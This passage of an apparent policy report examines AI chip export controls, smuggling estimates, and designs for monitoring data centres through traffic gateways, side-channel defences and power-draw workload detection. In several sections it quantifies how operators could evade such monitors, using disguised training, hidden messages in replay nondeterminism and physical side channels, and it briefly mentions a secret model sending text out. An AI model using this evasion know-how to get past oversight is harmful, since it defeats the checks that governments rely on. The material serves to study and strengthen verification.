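A chip in an approved location may still be used for prohibited work. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's signed reply would be the same in both cases. A regulator would need the cloud company's customer records to tell them apart, and a customer can use a shell company to conceal its identity.

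A chip's location is even less informative when the chip is legally in China. The United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 there, on terms meant to keep the chips away from military and blacklisted users. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these terms as very hard to verify, because buyers can redirect chips after import and China does not clearly separate civilian and military work. Measuring signal round-trip times could not detect most such transfers. A civilian laboratory and a military one may be 10 kilometres apart, which changes the round-trip time by only a tenth of a millisecond.

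Location checks don't stop people from using chips remotely. A developer in Beijing who rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet gets the same computing power as one who smuggles them home, and the rented GPUs will pass every location check. The defence bill would therefore also direct Commerce to require licences for remote access to AI chips. Enforcing that rule means checking who the customers are and, if the rule restricts certain kinds of work, what the chips are computing.

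## Chips outside the scheme: smuggled, altered, older and foreign-made

Location checks, licences and secure enclosures only affect chips that have them. A government could require manufacturers to build such a mechanism into every new AI chip, but the requirement would not cover chips already sold, gaming cards that workshops rebuild for data centres, or chips from countries that reject the rule. Smugglers can also carry chips of any kind to buyers the rule is meant to exclude.

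Chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which the research organisation Epoch AI measures in 8-bit operations per second. A B200 counts as a little over two.

### Chips already sold

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that about 20 million H100-equivalents were sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. Both figures are based on company accounts and analysts' estimates, not a count of working chips.

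Most of these chips belong to a few companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. A government can regulate five large companies through ordinary reporting rules and inspections, even if their chips have no mechanism. The other 29%, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, has many more owners.

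The five companies will also replace their chips eventually. If they sell the old ones instead of scrapping them, the chips move to owners who are harder to regulate. Old hardware can become more valuable, as Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card did. Firmware updates would bring chips into the scheme only if their owners cooperated.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, these chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

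Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

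Epoch AI's estimate combines two calculations. One starts with cases in indictments and news reports, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It subtracts an allowance for false allegations and failed shipments, then adds one for undetected smuggling, which affects the result most. If 200,000 of the known H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, while a rate of 10% would imply 2 million. Epoch AI considers both rates possible.

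The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Journalists found dozens of sellers in 2024, some offering a few dozen chips a month and others thousands. This calculation gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first.

The three estimates in the table support each other less than they seem to. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its seller calculation on the CNAS model.

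Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the largest US smuggling case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents moved along this one route. Differences in how the two countries record trade could explain part of the gap. CSET calls it "indisputable" that smugglers are diverting chips to China and other unauthorised countries, but says the exact volume is unknown.

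### The prosecutions

The largest case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and others over servers containing Nvidia chips. Prosecutors say the group sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed servers on to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, although other passages suggest that most of the servers went there.

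On 8 December, prosecutors announced that they had also charged Shuwei Shao and alleged that the group acted partly for the Singaporean company Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, and no court has yet tested these claims.

The new charges may lower Epoch AI's total. In April, Epoch counted Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, of 141,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents. If the same servers appear in both, the known cases add up to less than 300,000 H100-equivalents, and perhaps as little as 170,000.

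Two alleged smuggling schemes involved deceiving inspectors. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the group in the Super Micro case shipped the real servers to China and then showed US inspectors replicas. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes an earlier case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre, and sent them to China after the inspectors had left. A replica could not have signed a random number with a chip's secret key, and repeated location checks might have revealed that the chips in the earlier case had been moved.

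In one smaller case, federal authorities arrested a California company owner accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In another, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds a common pattern of respectable-looking companies, stops in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods.

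### Gaming cards rebuilt for data centres

Since October 2023, US exporters have also needed permission to send some consumer graphics cards to China. The best known is Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Workshops in China remove its processor, solder it to a new circuit board with 48 gigabytes, and add a slimmer cooler so that several cards fit in one server.

The extra memory lets the card run larger models. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up) takes up about 35 gigabytes if each parameter uses four bits, so it fits on the rebuilt card but not on the original.

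Training a large model is harder. An RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's 8-bit speed, so about three cards match one H100 in arithmetic. But the card has no NVLink, so it exchanges data over PCIe at about 64 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for an H100. A cluster of these cards would spend much of its time waiting for data.

There seems to be no reliable public count of rebuilt cards. Even a hypothetical 300,000 of them would add only 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the world's stock. Extending the rule to gaming cards would close this gap, but regulators would have to deal with millions of ordinary owners and lose the advantage of controlling only a tiny fraction of all chips.

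### Huawei and other manufacturers

Huawei is the most important manufacturer that could stay outside a US-led scheme. By most estimates, its Ascend 910C performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about four-fifths as many as an H100 and a third as many as a B200.

Huawei's output is much further behind. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That ratio could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

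The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these give Nvidia a 99-fold lead, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would have 11 times as much memory but would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

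By then, slow chips will limit Huawei as much as scarce memory does. Its factories cannot make transistors as small as those in Nvidia's chips. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030.

A small share of the world's AI chip output can still fill a large data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company statements that a site of Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The site uses 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Decoder's figures for all the world's chips imply around 0.7 kilowatts, although the two estimates may not count power in the same way.

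Whether developers can train leading models on such chips is less certain. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported in 2025 that large training runs on Ascend chips were difficult but not impossible, because the supply was split among many developers and defects were common. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since said that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If it is, a state with its own chipmaker can already carry out a large project without using any chips that foreign regulators control.

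### What companies may sell in China at the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and slower chips to China, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip qualifies for this review if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, while a B200 scores about 36,000, so BIS would normally refuse to license B200 exports to China.

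The exporter may send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory currently checks only the chip's performance and functions, but it could conveniently check for an on-chip mechanism too if the law required one.

China has limited sales more tightly than the United States. In May 2026, the Commerce Department cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. The Financial Times later put the limit at 100,000. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each. China licenses imports case by case to protect its own chipmakers. Companies must also keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026)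 in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Many of the chips may go to Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China.

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so ten full allowances would come to between 750,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The current rules would not require any of these H200s to have an on-chip mechanism.

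Another US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips going to foreign data centres that supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. Data centres that already serve these Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter reports the sale.

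### How quickly new chips would replace the old ones

Suppose participating manufacturers had put a mechanism in every new chip from the start of 2026. Older chips would then have totalled about 20 million H100-equivalents. The other figures are assumptions: participating manufacturers sell 20 million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei and others outside the scheme sell 0.5 million, and owners scrap 20% of all chips each year.

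| Years after the start | Older chips (millions) | New chips from outside makers (millions) | Chips with the mechanism (millions) | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 45% |
| 2 | 12.8 | 0.9 | 36.0 | 28% |
| 3 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 48.8 | 19% |
| 4 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 59.0 | 14% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 67.2 | 11% |

The uncovered share falls by almost nine-tenths, but uncovered computing power falls only from 20 million to 8.2 million H100-equivalents. Most of the fall in the share comes from adding new chips, which doesn't remove old ones. If owners scrapped a third of their chips each year, not counting those sold second-hand, 3.9 million would be left after five years.

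A later start would leave more chips outside the scheme. The Chip Security Act might require a basic mechanism by December 2027. At the same sales and scrapping rates, the stock of older chips would by then have grown to about 49 million H100-equivalents, and 16 million of them would still be in use five years later.

Smuggling does not change these totals, because a smuggled new chip still has its mechanism. The scheme stops covering the chip only if someone disables the mechanism, or if the mechanism just reports the chip's location and the new owner disconnects the chip.

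### What 8.2 million H100-equivalents could do

A chip in a training run typically reaches less than half its top speed. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, it completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. The number of chips needed for a 90-day training run is then:

| Size of training run (operations) | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the 8.2 million |
|---|---|---|
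| 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act | 3,200 | 0.04% |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 4% |

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 200 billion operations to produce one. An H100 running at a tenth of its 16-bit speed could therefore produce around 500 tokens per second. If each copy of the model works as an agent and writes 50 tokens per second, 10,000 chips could run 100,000 agents at once. The chips could be spread across many places, because separate copies of a model don't need to exchange data constantly.

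### Enough for one project, or too scattered to use?

One view is that these leaks defeat the whole scheme, because a rule-breaker needs only enough chips for one project. On the figures above, that might be 32,000 out of 8.2 million. The Super Micro case alone allegedly involved 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times as many. If so, covering 95% of the world's chips rather than 89% would make little difference.

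The opposing view is that a worldwide total is a poor guide to what one group can assemble. Large training runs need chips that work well together, fast connections, a lot of power and spare parts. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reports that Nvidia made this argument to the Financial Times, calling data centres built from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". Nvidia said it provides service and support only for authorised products.

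Buying chips in small lots is also slow and risky. One Chinese seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 300 per order, 32,000 chips would take 107 orders. If each order had a 1% chance of exposing the buyer, the chance of being exposed at least once would be about 66%. Smuggled chips can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At a normal price of $30,000 each, 32,000 chips would cost $960 million, or $1.4–1.9 billion with the smuggler's markup.

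Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling, so its argument should be treated with some caution. The same Financial Times investigation found a Chinese company selling B200s in ready-built racks, so buyers don't always have to assemble a cluster from loose parts. The Super Micro defendants also allegedly dealt in complete servers.

The evidence suggests that partial coverage would be a real obstacle to a company or criminal group trying to train a large model in secret. It would do much less to stop a state that has its own chipmaker and can build a site like Horinger openly. It would also do little to stop someone from running a stolen or published model on a few thousand old chips.

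### Better algorithms

CNAS notes that as chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to produce a model with a given dangerous ability. Suppose the computing power needed halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, so a 90-day run would need 1,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000. Over the same period, the uncovered stock in the example shrinks by a factor of 2.4 and the requirement by a factor of 32, so the remaining chips could support about 13 times as many such projects as the full 20 million could at the start.

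The result is different if the danger comes from having the most capable model. Ansari cites research showing that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it would grow a thousandfold in five years, and a rule-breaker with a fixed stock of old chips would fall far behind. Partial coverage is therefore better at preserving a lead than at preventing anyone from gaining a particular ability.

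### Training across many sites

A developer who cannot gather 32,000 chips in one building might spread them over 32 sites, but communication between the sites would slow training. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates to the model after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, this is roughly 200 gigabytes, which would take 16 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second. If the calculations in each step take 10 seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data.

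Researchers have developed methods that let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. If the sites exchange data only once every 100 steps, the same 16-second delay follows 1,000 seconds of work and adds 1.6% to the training time. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the developer may need more steps to get an equally good model.

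*China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl, describes a Chinese network linking 40 cities that reportedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. This is weak evidence about secret training, because the network has its own optical fibre, whereas a smuggler would have to use ordinary commercial links and avoid drawing attention to the traffic. The 98% figure also does not establish how well the network would train a leading model.

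Spreading out would also make a project harder to find. A site with 1,000 chips uses roughly a megawatt, as many ordinary buildings do, while Horinger's 170 megawatts require cooling equipment that is visible from space. Ansari adds that software that recognises AI training becomes less accurate when a developer divides the work among several cloud companies.

Public tests of multi-site training on tens of thousands of chips would show how far scattered hardware can replace a large cluster. The argument that scattered chips are hard to use would be much weaker if the efficiency loss were 10%, but would remain strong if such runs needed three times as many chips. Regulators would also need to know how many old chips are scrapped and how many are resold, which sales data don't show. The most important unknown about Huawei is its access to foreign memory. A scheme to prevent a particular AI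 ability also depends on how much computing power that ability requires, and nobody has a reliable figure for most of the abilities that worry governments.

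## Monitoring a data centre without trusting its chips

A verifier could also leave the chips as they are, assume that the owner controls them completely, and monitor what enters and leaves the building. Because this needs no new chips, it could cover older and foreign-made ones that have no safety mechanism, as long as their owner declares the building they are in.

Cankaya and colleagues published a detailed design for this kind of monitoring in April 2026. An operator could still train a model in secret, but the design aims to make that pointless by preventing the model and its outputs from leaving the building unnoticed.

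### From the outgoing cable to the hash

The operator first cuts every connection between the cluster and the outside world except a set of fibre links, all of which pass through a gateway device. The gateway handles data after the data centre has removed the internet encryption. The process then has four steps:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet that the operator could choose freely, such as port numbers and padding, because those choices could spell out a hidden message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message.
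2. It computes a hash of the packets' contents, a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the data.
3. The verifier receives only the hash, and the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the model on the same prompts and hashes the answers. If the hashes match, the cluster did the work the operator declared.

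After enough matches, the verifier can also conclude that the cluster had little time left for anything else.

The hashes protect the operator's secrets only if each one covers enough text. A language model chooses each token from about 200,000 possibilities. If the gateway hashed one token at a time, a verifier could hash every possible token and use the results to read any answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

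### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

The gateway needs random numbers to overwrite the packets. Whoever chose them alone could use them to send messages, so the operator and the verifier generate them together. Each picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they agree. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. Neither side can control the result, because the hash prevents it from changing its number after seeing the other's.

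The operator and the verifier check each other's devices with passive optical splitters, which send part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre. The verifier's processor computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the verifier receives nothing else. One of the operator's devices then re-times the hashes, in case the verifier's processor is encoding information in small delays. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device has not changed the hashes.

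Each side relies on its own processors and on optical parts that contain no circuits, so nobody has to prove that a shared chip is free of hardware Trojans.

Stock exchanges already use similar taps to record trading, and other researchers have built devices that rewrite packets at 100 gigabits per second. But the complete gateway exists only as a design and a slow software simulation. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

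### Storing a year of traffic and sampling it

Storage would cost little compared with the cluster itself. If 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second, and each token leaves in its own 200-byte message, the operator has to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the drives would cost €22.5 million, which is under 1% of the price of the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues call this a pessimistic upper bound, since operators could compress the data and put several tokens in each message.

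If an operator hid a one-terabyte model in that year of traffic, it would make up less than a millionth of the total, and 300 random checks would almost certainly miss it. The verifier would need about 3.8 million checks for a 95% chance of finding it. At 150 tokens per check, those checks would total 570 million tokens, which the cluster produces in only about three seconds, although the facility would also have to process the prompts.

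### Replaying the work exactly

A check can expose a hidden message only if the replay gives the same answer as the original, and AI chips do not always give exactly the same result twice. They round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. If a chip keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, the total rounds to 101. Differences like this occasionally change which token a model picks.

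A verifier who tolerates such differences leaves room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these messages could carry about 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An operator who instead encoded messages in faked hardware failures could send only about one kilobit a day.

The remedy is to make the replay exact. The operator would log the software version, the random seeds and which requests the chips processed together, so that the facility could repeat the additions in the same order. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes a leading model's answers repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. But every monitored operator would have to run its models this way.

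Both sides must also accept the replay facility, which handles the operator's data in readable form. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a way to inspect code together and run it on private data from several organisations. For state secrets, Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on confidential computing against the United States or China, and proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

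### Blocking the other ways out

The design assumes that data can leave only through the gateway, which requires physical control of the building. Radio signals, power cables, cooling pipes and concealed fibres can all carry data past it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes cheap defences that aim to limit leaks to a few kilobits per second rather than stop them all. At 5 kilobits per second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

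The defences rely on a basic law of communication. A channel can carry at most *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second, where *B* is its range of frequencies in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. With a range of one megahertz and a signal as powerful as the noise, the limit is one megabit per second. If the verifier makes the signal a thousand times weaker than the noise, the limit falls to about 1.4 kilobits per second.

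Filters on the power cables and metal enclosures around each group of eight racks would weaken the signal, and jammers would add noise. Sensors given the jamming pattern could subtract it and detect anything left over. Letting the cooling water fall through air at one point would stop sound from travelling along it. Inspectors would arrive unannounced to look for hidden transmitters, and would take some machines apart.

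MIRI estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost $35,000–150,000, about 0.1–0.5% of the racks' $32 million value. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 174 groups of eight racks, so it would need $6–26 million of parts. Guards cost extra, and each inspection that destroys ten racks would cost about $40 million. The estimate is rough because it comes from three weeks of research and the price of power filters was hard to determine.

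These enclosures are much simpler than the ones meant to protect a chip's keys, because guards watch them and they do not have to detect a fine needle. But the scheme is meant to work only against covert attackers.

A few kilobits per second is more useful for sending text than for copying models. At five kilobits per second, or about 600 letters, a secret model inside the building could send out roughly 100 words every second. MIRI suggests periodically wiping the machines' memory to make such use harder. The verifier would also want some evidence of what the chips are doing.

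### Reading a chip's work from its power cable

Training and inference (running a finished model) draw power in different patterns. Each training step ends with an update to the model's parameters, during which the chip mostly waits for memory and its power use dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an outsider could recognise this pattern. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second in five-second recordings.

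The researchers made 930 recordings of honest work, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity. Software sorted the recordings by 30 features, most of them describing how quickly the current rose and fell. It decided first whether the chip was doing AI work and then whether that work was training. On models it had not seen, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

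In another 680 recordings, the researchers had disguised training as inference by breaking it up, slowing it down or mixing it with other work. These disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. The table shows the share of training recordings that the software recognised.

| Recordings | Software that had seen only honest work | Software that had also seen the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 94–100% | 100% |
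| Three of the disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| The hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The hardest disguise, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The extra rule checks for the brief dip in power during an update. It works well, but it targets the disguise that had fooled the software, so its success is only weak evidence of how well the method would detect a new disguise. The study also used a single GPU, whereas a large training run uses thousands.

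A chip's own sensors can provide similar evidence without a probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings such as temperature, power and memory use to recognise training with 98.2% accuracy on nine GPU models. Their work goes further than the 95% result from Heim and colleagues because they tested 20 families of disguise. Accuracy fell to 43–87% against the hardest disguises. An owner who controls the software could also fake the readings, so the method needs the kind of tamper-resistant chip that outside monitoring is meant to avoid relying on.

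### Flagging anything the operator did not declare

A verifier can learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else, so it doesn't have to guess how other work might be disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a November test of this approach on an H200. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training it had not encountered before. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

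It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 monitored GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is very uncertain, because the chip was active for only about half an hour of the test.

An alarm is also ambiguous, since the undeclared activity it detects might be a forbidden training run, a maintenance test or a scientific calculation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. A hash mismatch does not prove a violation either, since a hardware fault could cause it. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate, or an operator could pass off every violation as a malfunction.

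A more serious weakness is that the detector learns from recordings made on the operator's own chip. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training, and there was no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recordings and later test the detector with training that closely resembles the declared work.

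### One meter for the whole building

Fitting a probe to every GPU would be expensive, but a meter on the building's main supply might be enough to detect a large training run. In such a run, thousands of GPUs compute and then exchange results in step, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing power. No one has yet confirmed these results with measurements from a real data centre.

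A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computing took place. The energy needed for one operation on an Nvidia A100 varies about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format. An operator could declare that work was done in an energy-intensive way, do it more efficiently, and use the saved energy for undeclared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate that in the worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

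If the verifier can rerun the declared work and measure the energy it needs, the limit falls to 5.9% under the strictest conditions. Combining replay with power measurement therefore works much better than using a power meter alone. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 5.9% is still equivalent to the full capacity of about 5,900 chips.

### Hidden sites and the power to stop a violation

Taps and meters can't monitor a building that the verifier doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that, as dangerous work needs fewer chips, monitoring declared sites should remain possible but finding hidden ones will become intractable. Electricity records could help find them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) argues that these records could reveal a site with as few as 16 H100s,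 unless it shares a meter with a much larger customer.

Monitoring also cannot stop a violation as it happens. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest shutting down the whole building as a last resort, which would be easy if all its power came through one point. But inspectors could do this only until the host government expelled them, as North Korea did with nuclear inspectors.

### Outside monitoring and on-chip enforcement compared

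| | On-chip enforcement | Outside monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier has to trust | The chip's design, factory, firmware and signing keys, and its resistance to the owner's tools | Its own taps and meters, the replay facility, and the people guarding the building |
| Which chips it can cover | New chips, and older ones if their firmware can enforce a licence | Any chip in a declared building |
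| How fast it reacts | At once if a guarantee processor blocks the work; days or weeks if a licence has to expire | Seconds for a power alarm; until someone replays the work for a hash |
| What happens if the owner expels the inspectors | The chip stops when its licence runs out, unless the owner breaks the lock | The verifier knows at once, but the chips keep running |

Outside monitoring could probably start sooner than on-chip enforcement, because it uses parts already on sale. Of the mechanisms Ansari rated, most of those best suited to verifying a treaty are speculative or still need research, while those ready to use have limited value for treaties. However, on-chip enforcement places fewer demands on the host country, since a licensed chip does not need a foreign guard beside it every day.

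The two approaches could also support each other. Petrie and Aarne's idea of tying licence renewals to a record of the chip's work is weak if the record comes from a TEE whose output the owner can forge. A record from the verifier's own taps would avoid this weakness.
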